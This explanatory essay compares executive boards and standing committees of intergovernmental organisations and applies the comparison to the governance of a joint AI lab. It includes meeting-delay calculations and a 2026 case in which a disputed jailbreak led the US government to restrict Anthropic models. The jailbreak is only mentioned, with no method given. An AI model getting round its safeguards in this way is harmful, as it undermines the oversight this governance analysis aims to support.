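# Executive boards and standing committees between member-state councils and management

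## Councils, managers and the bodies between them

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, to handle some matter jointly. Examples include the World Health Organization, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. The number of these organisations grew from 37 in 1909 to 251 in 1999. *Executive Boards in International Organizations* (Martinez-Diaz, 2008) takes these figures from the Union of International Associations, which keeps a register of such bodies.

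Unlike a conference, an organisation of this kind has a permanent staff, which lets states respond in real time when circumstances change (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks 2019). But the member governments seldom meet, and questions come up between meetings that they would rather not leave to employees. Most organisations therefore have a board or committee of government representatives that meets more often than the full membership and supervises the staff on the members' behalf.

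### Three levels

The full council, in which every member state has a seat, holds the highest authority in the organisation. Management consists of the director-general or chief executive and the staff, who run the organisation. The standing body ranks between the two. It is any permanent board or committee of member-state representatives that acts between sessions of the full council. In the structure that Martinez-Diaz describes as typical, the standing body usually appoints the chief executive and oversees the daily running of the organisation, and the chief executive answers for the work of the staff. At the IMF, for instance, the full council is made up of ministers and central bank governors, who have delegated most of their powers to an Executive Board, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

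Saz-Carranza, Federo and colleagues, in *The Boards of International Governmental Organizations*, examined the 69 organisations that have member governments on every continent and found that 57 had a unit ranking between the chief executive and the full membership. Some of the coding is debatable, since it puts the United Nations among the twelve without a board despite the Security Council, but such units are clearly common.

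The same researchers compare the three levels to a company's shareholders, board of directors and chief executive. The comparison is useful but inexact. A company may have a million shareholders who have never met, whereas an international organisation has at most 193 owners and each knows who the others are. Shareholders can also judge a company by its profits, but nobody can judge a health agency or a research laboratory that way, so a board of government representatives has a harder time telling whether the staff are doing well.

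A body's name is a poor guide to its level. The Union of International Associations' *Types of International Organization* lists "executive committee", "administrative council", "standing committee" and "permanent committee" among the usual titles for the smaller body. The word "council" is especially misleading. Martinez-Diaz treats the Council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, as the equivalent of an executive board. Standing bodies are not always small, either. Some have a seat for every member state and differ from the full council in their lower rank and the frequency of their meetings.

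### Why full councils meet rarely

In *Structure of IOs*, a lecture on the law of international institutions, Annoni (2018) gives once a year as an example of how often the full membership meets, and describes the executive body as meeting and deciding at shorter notice. Full meetings are infrequent partly because they are expensive. Every state has to send a delegation, and the organisation has to house the meeting, translate the papers and pay interpreters. Ministers' time is scarcer than money. A minister who sits on the council of a research organisation also has a department to run and a parliament to face, so it is hard to find a date that suits forty ministers.

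The need for instructions is less visible from outside but probably matters more. A delegate in a full council speaks for a government. Before the session, officials in the capital have to read the proposal, and the ministry in charge has to consult other ministries with a stake in it, such as the finance ministry if the proposal costs money or the defence ministry if it affects security. Once they agree on a position, they send the delegate instructions. If the proposal then changes during the negotiation, the delegate may have to ask for new ones. An emergency session can bring delegates together within days, but it doesn't shorten this process, and delegates without instructions can do little except listen.

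These problems get worse as membership grows, and the organisations that Saz-Carranza and colleagues analysed had 134 members on average. The researchers measured board size as the number of directors divided by the number of member states, and the average was about one director for every three states. They expected this ratio to rise with membership, because a state that cannot predict how its many fellow members will behave should press for its own seat. They found instead that a smaller share of members sits on the board as membership grows, which they attribute to the difficulty of coordinating a large group.

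### Why governments keep some decisions

Rare meetings matter because governments are unwilling to let the staff decide everything. Critics fault governments as often for withholding authority from staff as for supervising them too loosely. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, records both complaints about the United Nations: that states would not give peacekeepers in Bosnia and Rwanda the authority to act, and that UN officials spend donors' money before drawing up the budget.

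One worry is that staff may pursue their own aims instead of the member states'. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent that has its own aims and knows more about the work than the principal does. The problem is more awkward in international organisations because the principal is a group of states. *Management and Governance of Intergovernmental Organizations*, by Federo, Saz-Carranza and Esteve, reviews the research on this point. Staff can play one member state off against another. Where members decide by unanimity, they also struggle to agree on how to monitor the staff, which gives the staff even more freedom.

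In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2015) distinguish two ways a state can give up authority when it joins an organisation. In delegation, states hand tasks to an international agent such as a secretariat, mainly to avoid having to negotiate everything themselves. In pooling, they make decisions in a collective body, where each may keep or surrender its national veto. Hooghe and Marks found that the broader the range of policies an organisation covers, the more its members delegate and the less they pool. One plausible reason is that states joining an organisation with a wide remit cannot foresee what will come to a vote, so they keep their vetoes as insurance.

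There is some evidence, though thin, that higher stakes also make member states more reluctant to delegate. Saz-Carranza and colleagues found that organisations with larger budgets gave their boards fewer duties, and interpreted this as a sign that states with more to lose keep more power with the full membership. But they measured duties solely by whether the board may dismiss the head of the staff, and only about one in twenty of the 42 organisations in the analysis had a board with that power. *The International Authority Database*, a broader survey of powers, supports the general point that states remain largely in control of policy making in most organisations.

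The worry about losing decisions to staff is separate from the worry about losing them to other governments, and the difference matters for everything a standing body does. Moving a decision from the full council to a board of government representatives keeps it away from the staff, but a particular government may still lose control of it if that government has no seat on the board or can be outvoted there.

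### Reserved, delegated and prepared decisions

A reserved decision is one that the founding treaty or the council's rules leave to the member governments rather than management. Admitting a new member state is a familiar example. The director-general can receive the application, answer questions about it and report on the applicant, but cannot admit it.

A delegated decision is one that the full council has authorised another body to take within stated limits. For example, a council may let its finance committee approve purchase contracts up to a fixed sum. Once the committee approves such a contract, the organisation can sign it the next morning, and the council learns of it later or not at all.

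A prepared decision is one that a standing body negotiates and the full council formally adopts. Annual budgets are often made this way, with officials negotiating the figures for weeks before ministers adopt them in a few minutes. European Union legislation is another example. In a document on AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, the Council of the EU (2025) invited the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors to the Union negotiate, to endorse a compromise text so that the ministers could agree on it.

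A decision can be both reserved and delegated. "Reserved" means that management may not take it. Whether a standing body may take it depends on the treaty and on what the council has authorised. A standing body has less power when it only prepares a decision than when the decision is delegated to it. Its preparation reduces the ministers' work, but the decision has no force until the full council adopts it.

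### The argument for a standing body in a joint AI lab

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several governments found and oversee to develop advanced AI models. Chatham House reports that some academics and policymakers want one modelled on CERN. Seven European governments and the European Commission have launched a European Future AI Initiative to create a laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders of a joint lab have to balance decisiveness against oversight, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations puts it in its proposal *CERN for AI*. The lab may act too late if it has to wait for ministers to meet, but the governments lose control of it if its staff decide everything.

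The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a standing board of member representatives and leaves ultimate control with the member countries. The case for a standing body rests on five premises. If all five hold, the lab gets timely political approval, meaning a decision the member governments answer for, without handing reserved decisions to its staff. Each premise needs its own test, because a design that supports one can undermine another. For example, cutting a board from thirty seats to ten might make it faster but would leave twenty governments without a seat.

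1. Some reserved decisions arise between sessions and cannot wait. A decision "cannot wait" if delay until the next session would cost the governments more than they gain by deciding in full council. The premise is false if the council can foresee every such decision and settle it in advance, or if a few months' delay does no serious harm. It is also false if the urgent decisions all turn out to be ones that governments are content to leave to management. The lab would then have no need of a standing body for this purpose, whatever other uses it might find for one.

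2. A standing body can take them in time. How fast that is depends on the decision: a theft of the lab's models might call for an answer within hours, a large contract within weeks. The premise is false if the representatives need as long to get instructions from their capitals as ministers would, or if a single member can stall the vote past the point where it matters. It can also be true of one kind of decision and false of another, so an average speed would prove little.

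3. The council can delegate them and still keep its hold on them. This fails at once if the founding treaty forbids the council to pass the power on. It fails less obviously if the council may delegate but has no practical way to limit, correct or withdraw what it has given. Irreversible acts are the hard case. If the lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no later vote can call them back. And a council can hold on too tightly: if every delegated decision has to return to the council before it takes effect, the delay returns with it.

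4. The standing body's approval counts as the member governments' approval. The premise is false if governments without a seat do not regard themselves as bound, or if their lawyers can show that they are not. It can be false even where every state has a seat, if the representatives vote without authority from home. Martinez-Diaz describes a long chain of delegation that runs from citizens to the staff of an international organisation, in which the people at each link tend to follow whoever stands directly above them. The longer the chain, the likelier it is that what comes out at the far end differs from what the governments wanted.

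5. The standing body makes the decision itself and does not merely endorse the staff's choice. A vote is not enough to establish this. The premise is false if the representatives see only the facts and the options that management selects for them, or if they lack the time or knowledge to reject a proposal. Martinez-Diaz sets out what a board needs if it is to act as a political check on the staff: members who owe their first loyalty to their capitals, access to information about what happens inside the organisation, a secretariat and advisers of its own, and close involvement in the detail of the work. A body without these could vote on every reserved decision the lab ever faced and leave the real choice, each time, to the people who wrote the papers.

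## Kinds of standing body

A standing body either has fewer seats than the full council or fills the seats with different people. This gives four kinds. The names used for them here are for convenience and are not legal terms.

- A *select board* seats representatives of some of the member states, who act for the whole organisation.
- A *deputies' committee* seats every member state, but through delegates who are more junior or more specialised than those in the full council. It ranks below the full council.
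- A *participants' board* seats the states that take part in a particular programme and pay for it. It decides only on that programme.
- An *expert board* seats people chosen for their own competence, who take no instructions from a government.

### Select boards

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Its full council, the Board of Governors, normally meets once a year, according to the IMF. The IMF has 191 members but only 25 directors on its Executive Board. Under its Articles of Agreement, the members elect these directors every two years. Some large members elect their own director, and the rest elect directors in groups called constituencies. One constituency listed by the Development Committee (2026), a forum of ministers from the IMF and the World Bank, consists of Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay.

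Votes on the board are weighted mainly by each member's quota, which is roughly its subscription to the Fund, so the United States has almost 17 per cent. A director casts all the votes of the states that elected him or her and cannot split them, even when those states (Chile and Argentina, for example) disagree. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, but some need 70 or 85 per cent. Martinez-Diaz reports that formal votes are rare because the chair usually declares a consensus, though everyone in the room knows how the votes would fall. Under the Articles, the board is in "continuous session" at headquarters, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office says means about three meetings a week.

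Under the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (WHO), the full council, called the Health Assembly, elects 34 member states, at least three from each region, and each names one person to the board. Terms last three years, and a third of the board changes every year. Each member has one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the 2008 edition of the *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Board of the World Health Organization* required two-thirds for important questions, such as the board's recommendation on the budget. The board must meet at least twice a year. In 2026 it met for six days in February and two days in May, according to WHO's *Executive Board* page.

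The IMF and WHO both have select boards. At the IMF, a state without a director of its own still has someone on the board who casts its votes, whereas around 160 WHO member states have nobody on the board to vote for them. Under WHO's 2008 rules, these states could attend board meetings, speak after the board members had spoken, and make a proposal if a board member seconded it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear power, fills the 35 seats on its Board of Governors in a third way. The outgoing board designates 13 members for a year, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology, overall and within each region. The General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two years. Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. The board usually meets five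 times a year. The designated seats are of particular interest for a joint AI lab because they guarantee a place to the states with the most technical capacity without giving them extra votes.

Changing the size of a select board can be slow. According to a 1998 WHO document, the Cook Islands asked in September 1995 for WHO's board to grow from 32 to 34 members. The Health Assembly adopted the amendment in 1998, but it came into force only in September 2005, after enough member states had ratified it. The treaty text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's official gazette, shows an earlier enlargement from 18 to 24. The IMF's governors can change the number of directors more easily, by an 85 per cent majority of the votes before any regular election, although this threshold lets the United States block a change alone. They have rarely used this power. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news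 site, described the addition of the 25th seat, for sub-Saharan Africa, as the first expansion since 1992.

### Deputies' committees

The European Union's Committee of Permanent Representatives, known as Coreper, has a seat for each of the 27 member states. It has two formations, each of which normally meets every week. The states' ambassadors to the Union sit in one, and their deputies sit in the other, which handles more technical subjects. Apart from procedural matters, Coreper only prepares decisions, which ministers often adopt without discussion, and it holds no formal votes. The ambassadors still keep count of support because they know the majority that ministers would need, which for most legislation is 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population.

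CERN's Finance Committee also seats every member state, but governments send officials who specialize in budgets and contracts. The committee meets several times a year, around the sessions of the CERN Council. A later section covers which decisions the Council delegates to it.

Around 2007, when Martinez-Diaz collected the figures, the board of the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, had one director from each member state and one from the European Commission, and it met ten times a year. Ordinary decisions required a double majority, meaning the support of at least a third of the directors, representing at least half of the bank's capital. Germany and France therefore couldn't pass a decision on their own, and neither could a large group of small shareholders.

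NATO's permanent representatives meet as the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest body, rather than as a deputies' committee. Every ally keeps an ambassador at headquarters in Brussels, and the 32 ambassadors meet at least once a week and decide by consensus without voting. A Council decision has the same standing whether ambassadors, foreign ministers or heads of government take it. Although the ambassadors are junior to the ministers, they do not have to send their text up to them, unlike Coreper.

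A joint AI lab could copy either arrangement with the same people. If the founding treaty lets the full council meet at ambassador level, it does not need to delegate any powers. But then no higher body can correct the ambassadors, apart from their own governments.

### Participants' boards

The European Space Agency (ESA) runs a mandatory science programme, to which all members contribute, and optional programmes in areas such as launchers and Earth observation. A member takes part in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested. Each programme has a board of participating states, so board sizes vary, and the boards generally meet a few times a year. Each member has one vote in the ESA Council, but a state outside an optional programme cannot vote on matters that concern only that programme.

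Programmes at OCCAR, the European armaments agency that manages joint weapons projects, can include governments that are not among its six member states. Turkey and Luxembourg, for instance, take part in its A400M military transport aircraft programme. A participants' board can therefore be smaller than the full council and still include states that have no seat on the council.

Contributions can also count towards votes rather than seats. The Global Environment Facility, which makes grants for environmental projects, had a council of 32 seats covering 177 countries when Martinez-Diaz studied it. A decision needed the support of 60 per cent of the participants and of countries providing 60 per cent of the contributions. Donors could block decisions, but recipients still had seats on the council.

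A government that stays out of an Earth-observation mission loses little if the mission fails, but one that declines to pay for a lab's large training run could still suffer if somebody steals the resulting model. Excluding that government from the board makes sense when the board is choosing a contractor, but much less sense when it is deciding whether to release the model.

### Expert boards

WHO's founders wanted its board to consist of individuals rather than governments. Under the constitution, the elected states designate "persons" who should be technically qualified in the field of health. For decades the organisation took this wording to mean that board members served in a personal capacity.

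WHO's *Review of the Constitution and regional arrangements of the World Health Organization* (1997) records a debate over that reading among a small group of board members. One objected that members in fact represented their countries and regions, and that the pretence weakened the board compared with the executive organs of other organisations. Others replied that official representatives would have to consult their authorities before every decision, which would slow the board a lot. Most of the group wanted members to keep serving in a personal capacity. According to WHO's manual, however, the Health Assembly clarified in 1998 that states should designate board members as their representatives, though members should still be technically qualified.

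The argument about speed matters because it bears on the premise that a standing body can act in time. It was weak for WHO's ordinary business, because a board that meets twice a year and gets its papers six weeks ahead has ample time to ask a ministry. It is stronger in an epidemic. The constitution lets the board take emergency measures, and a member who had to wait for instructions from their capital could delay them.

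An expert board gains speed but has less authority, because when members speak only for themselves, their vote is good advice that no government has approved. For the same reason, a pure expert board falls outside the definition of a standing body, which consists of member-state representatives. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee is one example. The Council appoints its scientists for their eminence, regardless of nationality, and they advise but don't decide. WHO's board before 1998 was a hybrid, since governments chose the members, who were then, in theory, independent of them.

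The founders of the IMF had the same disagreement. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, hoped the directors would come to see themselves mainly as international officials and press national interests only where clearly necessary. The US Treasury wanted national representatives, and it prevailed. Under the Articles, the Managing Director and the staff owe their duty entirely to the Fund, but the directors have no such obligation.

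Governments can keep their seats and still get some of the expertise by setting qualifications for their representatives. The IMF's Articles specified none for its directors, according to Martinez-Diaz, but Saz-Carranza and colleagues found that older organisations and those with larger budgets set stricter requirements for board members. The EIB took another approach in 2004, opening its board to up to six outside experts, three as directors and three as alternates, who join the discussion but cannot vote. Martinez-Diaz's interviews at the bank suggested that the experts improved the board's decisions, although the bank's own people are unlikely to be neutral judges of this.

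### Cases that do not fit

The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent and ten elected by the General Assembly for two years. A substantive decision needs nine votes, with no permanent member voting against. Its limited membership makes it a select board, and in the UN Charter all member states agree that it acts on their behalf. But it does not rank below the full council, the General Assembly. The Assembly did not delegate the Security Council's powers and cannot take them back, and it may not make a recommendation on a dispute the Security Council is dealing with unless asked. Saz-Carranza and colleagues counted the United Nations among the organisations without a board, which is easier to defend than it first appears if a board must rank below the full council.

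A lab's founders might write a small body with its own powers into the treaty so that nobody could dispute its authority in a crisis. That body could act quickly on behalf of all member states, but the full council could not correct it.

The General Council of the World Trade Organization (WTO) runs the organisation from day to day and seats every member, about 150 when Martinez-Diaz wrote. It counts as a deputies' committee because ministers meet above it, but it is much larger than people usually expect a board to be. A 2004 advisory report to the head of the WTO, which Martinez-Diaz cites, identified the lack of a smaller executive body as one of the main limits on the organisation's ability to make decisions efficiently.

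The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, had 55 members and 21 board seats. Six founding central banks could fill two seats each, or 12 of the 21, and another 38 members had no representation. This is an unusually closed select board, but Martinez-Diaz groups it with the EIB and the OECD under direct representation. He concedes that this description fits only the founders. His groups differ from the four kinds because he was asking what a board is good at, whereas the four kinds depend on who has a seat and in what capacity.

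### Four roles and three models

Martinez-Diaz compared the IMF's board with those of eleven other organisations. Six are development banks, including the EIB and the World Bank, and the others are the OECD, the BIS, WHO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Global Environment Facility. He argues that governments expect such boards to play four roles.

As a *political counterweight*, a board checks the staff's decisions against the national interests of its members. As *performance police*, it judges the staff against standards agreed by the whole membership, whether or not they suit a particular government at the time. As a *strategic thinker*, it works out how the organisation should adapt to external changes. As a *democratic forum*, it gives every member a hearing, and the process matters more than the outcome.

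The indicators he lists for each role measure whether a board has the right structure for the job, not how well it does it. The counterweight role calls for many single-country directors, short terms, easy recall by the capital, and enough staff for directors to follow what management is doing. A democratic forum needs a high ratio of seats to members, small constituencies with rotation, and voting rules that force the large members to look for allies. Strategic thinking needs a small board, twelve at most, of experienced members who stay for years and meet seldom. To police performance, a board needs a chair who is not also the chief executive, written standards, regular reports, and the power to reward or punish.

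No single board can do all four jobs well, because several of the indicators count in favour of one job and against another. Short terms keep directors loyal to their home government but remove them just as they have learned how the organisation works. Frequent meetings let a board intervene in detail but also overload it with detail. Every added seat gives another member a voice and makes serious discussion harder.

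The twelve organisations fall into three models. In the *delegate-and-control* model, used by the IMF, the World Bank and the regional development banks, a compact board works full time at headquarters and the chief executive chairs it. Most member states share a director, and votes are weighted. In the *direct representation* model, every member state has its own seat, the board meets six to twelve times a year, and votes are equal or need a double majority. In the *constituency-based oversight* model, used by WHO, UNDP and the Global Environment Facility, the board has more than thirty seats that rotate among regions or groups, and it meets two or three times a year. "Constituency" has a looser meaning here than at the IMF, because a WHO member elected from Africa casts only its own vote and not those of its neighbours.

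Martinez-Diaz grades the models as follows.

| Role | Delegate-and-control | Direct representation | Constituency-based oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political counterweight | Strong | Medium | Weak |
| Strategic thinker | Weak | Medium | Weak |
| Democratic forum | Medium | Strong | Strong |
| Performance police | Weak | Medium | Medium |

These grades are one scholar's judgement, and some could easily be one grade higher or lower. For example, he calls the delegate-and-control boards relatively ineffective as democratic forums but grades them "medium". None of the twelve organisations had performance standards for its chief executive, so the grades in the last row mostly show how much is missing. He chose the other eleven organisations because they resemble the IMF in some way, and none of them runs a laboratory.

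The bigger difficulty is that each model combines several features. Direct representation is rated only "medium" as a political counterweight because its boards meet at most monthly and stay further from the work. Neither trait comes from seating every member, since Coreper and NATO's ambassadors also seat everyone and meet weekly. With twelve cases in three clusters, it isn't possible to tell which feature of a model produces its strengths, and a designer has no reason to adopt all of a model's features together.

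A single board does not have to play every role, and when it is weak in one, governments often place that role elsewhere in the organisation. The EIB's board is fairly distant from daily business, but the bank's nine-member management committee has nationality rules, with four places always going to the four largest shareholders. At the OECD, officials from the capitals sit on the committees that work directly with the staff. In both cases, governments exercise control at a lower level of the organisation. Martinez-Diaz thinks this makes management's work more political, and a lab that wants its safety evaluations to stay technical should consider that drawback.

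The role of political counterweight matters most to the argument about a joint AI lab, because the standing body is supposed to supply governments' approval. The role of democratic forum comes next, since governments that were never heard are unlikely to treat a decision as theirs. Strategy can wait until the full council meets, or be left to advisers.

### Small, fast and permanent

Martinez-Diaz's figures from about 2006 to 2008 show that small size, speed and permanence don't necessarily go together in a standing body, though people who propose one often describe it as having all three. In the table, "resident" means that the members work full time at headquarters.

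| Board | Seats | Member states or central banks | Meetings | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank | 12 | 66 | 1–2 a week | Yes |
| BIS | 21 | 55 | 6 a year | No |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 23 | 63 | 1–2 a month | Yes |
| IMF | 24 | 185 | 3 a week | Yes |
| EIB | 28 | 28 | 10 a year | No |
| OECD | 31 | 30 | 12 a year | Yes |
| WHO | 34 | 193 | 2 a year | No |
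| UNDP | 36 | 192 | 3 a year | No |

Neither a board's size nor its members' residence at headquarters determines how often it meets. The smallest board in the table had half as many seats as the IMF's but met less often. The BIS board was slightly smaller than the IMF's and met six times a year, compared with about 150 times for the IMF's. The OECD's ambassadors lived at headquarters but met monthly. The IMF's board is small only in relation to the membership. By the twelve-seat standard that Martinez-Diaz takes from corporate practice, it was already twice as large as it should have been.

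How often a board meets determines how long a question has to wait for a meeting, though it is only a rough measure of speed. With WHO's two sessions in 2026, and assuming the next main session again opens in early February, a question that comes up on a random day waits more than three months on average for the board to convene, and one that comes up in June waits about eight. The IMF's board meets three times a week, so the average wait there is little more than a day. Neither figure includes the time governments need to decide, which may be longer than the wait for a meeting. Special sessions can shorten that wait, and WHO's 2008 rules let any ten board members demand one within thirty days.

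"Permanent" has several meanings, and a proposal should specify which one applies. WHO's board is permanent in that it always exists and keeps its powers between sessions, though it met for eight days in 2026. The IMF's board is also permanent in that its members are always at headquarters. On the Security Council, the permanent members are the five states that never have to stand for election. There is a separate dispute over whether directors who live at headquarters control the staff better or are merely absorbed by them.

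Size may be an easier problem for a joint AI lab than for the organisations in the table. The European Future AI Initiative began with seven governments and the European Commission. If each had a seat, there would be eight seats, well under the limit of twelve, and no founder would need to share a director or wait its turn. Martinez-Diaz thinks direct representation suits organisations with few, like-minded members. Such a lab would have to choose between a select board and a deputies' committee only if it grew, and its founders would be wise to write the rule for that choice into the treaty while they all still expect to keep a seat.

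## Decisions that cannot wait for the next council session

A proposal to the full council must wait for the next session, or for the one after that if its papers arrive too late. The average delay is therefore longer than half the interval between sessions, and it can be calculated from that interval and how far in advance papers are due.

### How long an item waits

Suppose that a body meets every *T* days and accepts a proposal only if the papers arrive at least *L* days before the session. A problem that comes up just before the deadline waits *L* days. One that comes up just after it has missed that session and waits for the following one, about *T* + *L* days in all. If problems come up at random, every delay between those limits is equally likely, so the average lies halfway between them:

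average wait = *T*/2 + *L*

The table applies this to three illustrative bodies.

| Body | Days between sessions (*T*) | Deadline for papers (*L*) | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly council | 91 | 28 | 28 | about 74 | 119 |
| Monthly body | 30 | 7 | 7 | 22 | 37 |
| Weekly body | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |

Meeting more often shortens the wait less than one might expect if the deadline for papers stays the same. A council that went from quarterly to monthly sessions but still wanted papers 28 days ahead would cut the average wait only to 43 days, and weekly sessions would still leave it above 31. The deadline is hard to shorten because delegates need instructions from their governments. A weekly body with a two-day deadline can act quickly only if its members can get instructions in that time.

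When a council meets twice a year, six months apart, an item waits three months on average for the next session, not counting the time added by the deadline. Uneven spacing lengthens the average wait because more problems come up in the longer gaps. If the gaps are three months and nine months, the average is 3.75 months.

The formula also assumes that the body decides at the first attempt. If it defers an item with probability *p* each time, the average wait grows by *T* × *p*/(1 − *p*). A quarterly council that deferred a third of its items at each meeting would add about 46 days, for a total of roughly 119. The same deferral rate would add three and a half days for a weekly body.

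The most important assumption is that problems come up at random. Staff who know in January that they will need a decision in June can file the papers for the right session, so the calendar does not delay them. The average wait matters only for decisions that nobody can schedule in advance.

### What a lab can plan

A lab has to find the computers, electricity and money for a large training run months ahead, so the council can take the matter up at an ordinary session. The lab usually has some warning of a release too, because it has to test the model first. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American developer spent weeks testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations before releasing the model in June 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump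 had signed an executive order under which the government could vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report.

A council with a month's notice of a decision can call a special session, but it cannot count on a quarterly session falling in time. Anthropic's releases in 2026 show the difficulty. The company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with fewer safeguards. A question raised on the day Mythos Preview launched might not have reached a quarterly council until after the launch of Mythos 5, 63 days later.

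If a council with a 28-day deadline for papers had met on 31 March and 30 June, all three launches would have fallen between its sessions. To approve them in March, the governments would have needed the papers by 3 March, five weeks before Mythos Preview and fourteen weeks before Fable 5, when the most important test results might not have existed. Otherwise the lab would have had to hold all three models until the end of June. Under such a calendar, testing that overran the deadline by one day would delay a release by another 91 days.

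The interval between launches measures how quickly a decision goes out of date, not how much harm a delay would do, so it doesn't prove that releases cannot wait. A joint lab that sells nothing might lose little by releasing a model in June instead of April, while one founded to keep pace with American or Chinese companies would lose more. The council could also approve a release in advance, provided the model passes certain tests, and some plans for a joint lab include such rules. The case for having a standing body decide on releases therefore rests mostly on convenience.

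### What a lab cannot plan

The events of June 2026 were harder to plan for. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using both models. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the reason as a disputed jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers, and by late evening the Associated Press reported that they were offline.

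A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) describes as a review of the national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

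The order was in force for 18 days. A quarterly council with a 28-day deadline could not have discussed it in an ordinary session before it ended. On average, a monthly body would have met four days after the government lifted the order. A weekly body would have met after five or six days, with most of the dispute still ahead. None of them could have met in the few hours Anthropic took to switch the models off.

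Anthropic is a company that answers to its own government, while a founding treaty might protect a joint lab from orders of this kind by its host state. But an order to exclude foreign nationals would cause a serious dispute in a joint lab, because it would shut out the staff and users of every other member state. Those governments would be unlikely to leave the reply to the director-general.

The episode also shows the risk of acting in haste. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but wanted a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". After watching a demonstration of the jailbreak, it thought the technique exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, many customers lost a tool for 18 days because of a minor problem. Waiting for a fuller review, however, would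 have left a dangerous tool in public hands if the government was right. The published facts do not show which of them was right, and a council that met within days might have been no better able to judge.

Switching the models off took an evening, but getting permission to switch them back on took two and a half weeks. A joint lab should expect a similar imbalance. The council can decide on an immediate response years in advance, for example by instructing the director-general to stop any training run in which tests show that the model can help to design a weapon. Most governments would be content to leave that step to management, since the lab can restart a stopped run and loses mainly time and money.

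Restarting, by contrast, requires somebody to judge whether the new safeguards are good enough for a danger that nobody had described when the council last met. Governments may disagree, and each day of argument leaves costly machines idle. The same division appears if somebody steals the model's weights. Management can disconnect the affected computers under standing instructions, but it can hardly decide whether to accuse a foreign state or warn governments outside the lab about the theft. It is even less able to decide what to do if the suspect is a member state.

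The table sorts these decisions by whether anyone can foresee them and how long they can wait. The last column is a rough judgement, since no joint AI lab has yet had to make them.

| Decision | Can the lab plan the date? | Can the council settle it in advance? | When delay begins to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Yes | Yes | Months |
| Release a model | Roughly | Partly, by setting tests | Weeks |
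| Stop a run because of a dangerous ability | No | Yes | Hours |
| Restart that run | No | Only in part | Days or weeks |
| Disconnect systems after a theft of weights | No | Yes | Hours |
| Respond politically to the theft | No | Hardly | Days |
| Answer an order that excludes some members' nationals | No | Hardly | Days |

The council can settle most of the decisions that must be made within hours beforehand, and those it cannot settle generally allow a few days. This pattern suits a standing body, because a committee of government representatives is unlikely to be good at deciding things in an hour.

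### Councils that met quickly

The full council need not wait for its next ordinary session either, and may be able to meet within days. CERN's Council met in extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to CERN Courier's *Council responds to Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2022). It had to decide whether to keep working with Russia, which had observer status and many scientists at the laboratory. The decision required the support of two-thirds of all member states, or 16 of the 23 (CERN, 2022). The proposal was dated the day of the session, so the Council evidently didn't require it several weeks in advance, though governments may well have seen drafts.

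CERN's *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council* (2022) contains the text that the Council adopted. The member states condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations with Russia and its institutions, both until further notice. They also promised to support Ukrainian scientists. According to CERN, the Council agreed on additional measures later in March.

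ESA took a little longer. Its Council met in Paris on 16 and 17 March, three weeks after the invasion, and agreed unanimously that it could not continue working with the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, to launch the ExoMars rover that year. ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022) reports that the Council told the director-general to suspend the cooperation and authorised a fast study of other ways to fly the mission. The meeting seems to have been an ordinary session, because the director-general was still planning to call an extraordinary one in the following weeks.

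These cases seriously weaken the premise. Twelve days is about half the average wait for the monthly body in the first table, so a monthly board that kept to its calendar would often have been slower than CERN's full Council of 23 states. A standing body that meets once a month therefore helps in an emergency only if it can also meet at short notice, and a council can give itself the same right.

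But the circumstances in March 2022 made a quick decision unusually easy. CERN's resolution notes that all 23 member states had already voted to deplore the invasion at an emergency session of the UN General Assembly. Their foreign ministries had settled the policy, and a delegate to CERN needed little more than permission to apply it. The facts were also public and widely reported. In a dispute over a dangerous model, the facts would be technical and probably secret, and several ministries would have to understand them before anyone could write a delegate's instructions.

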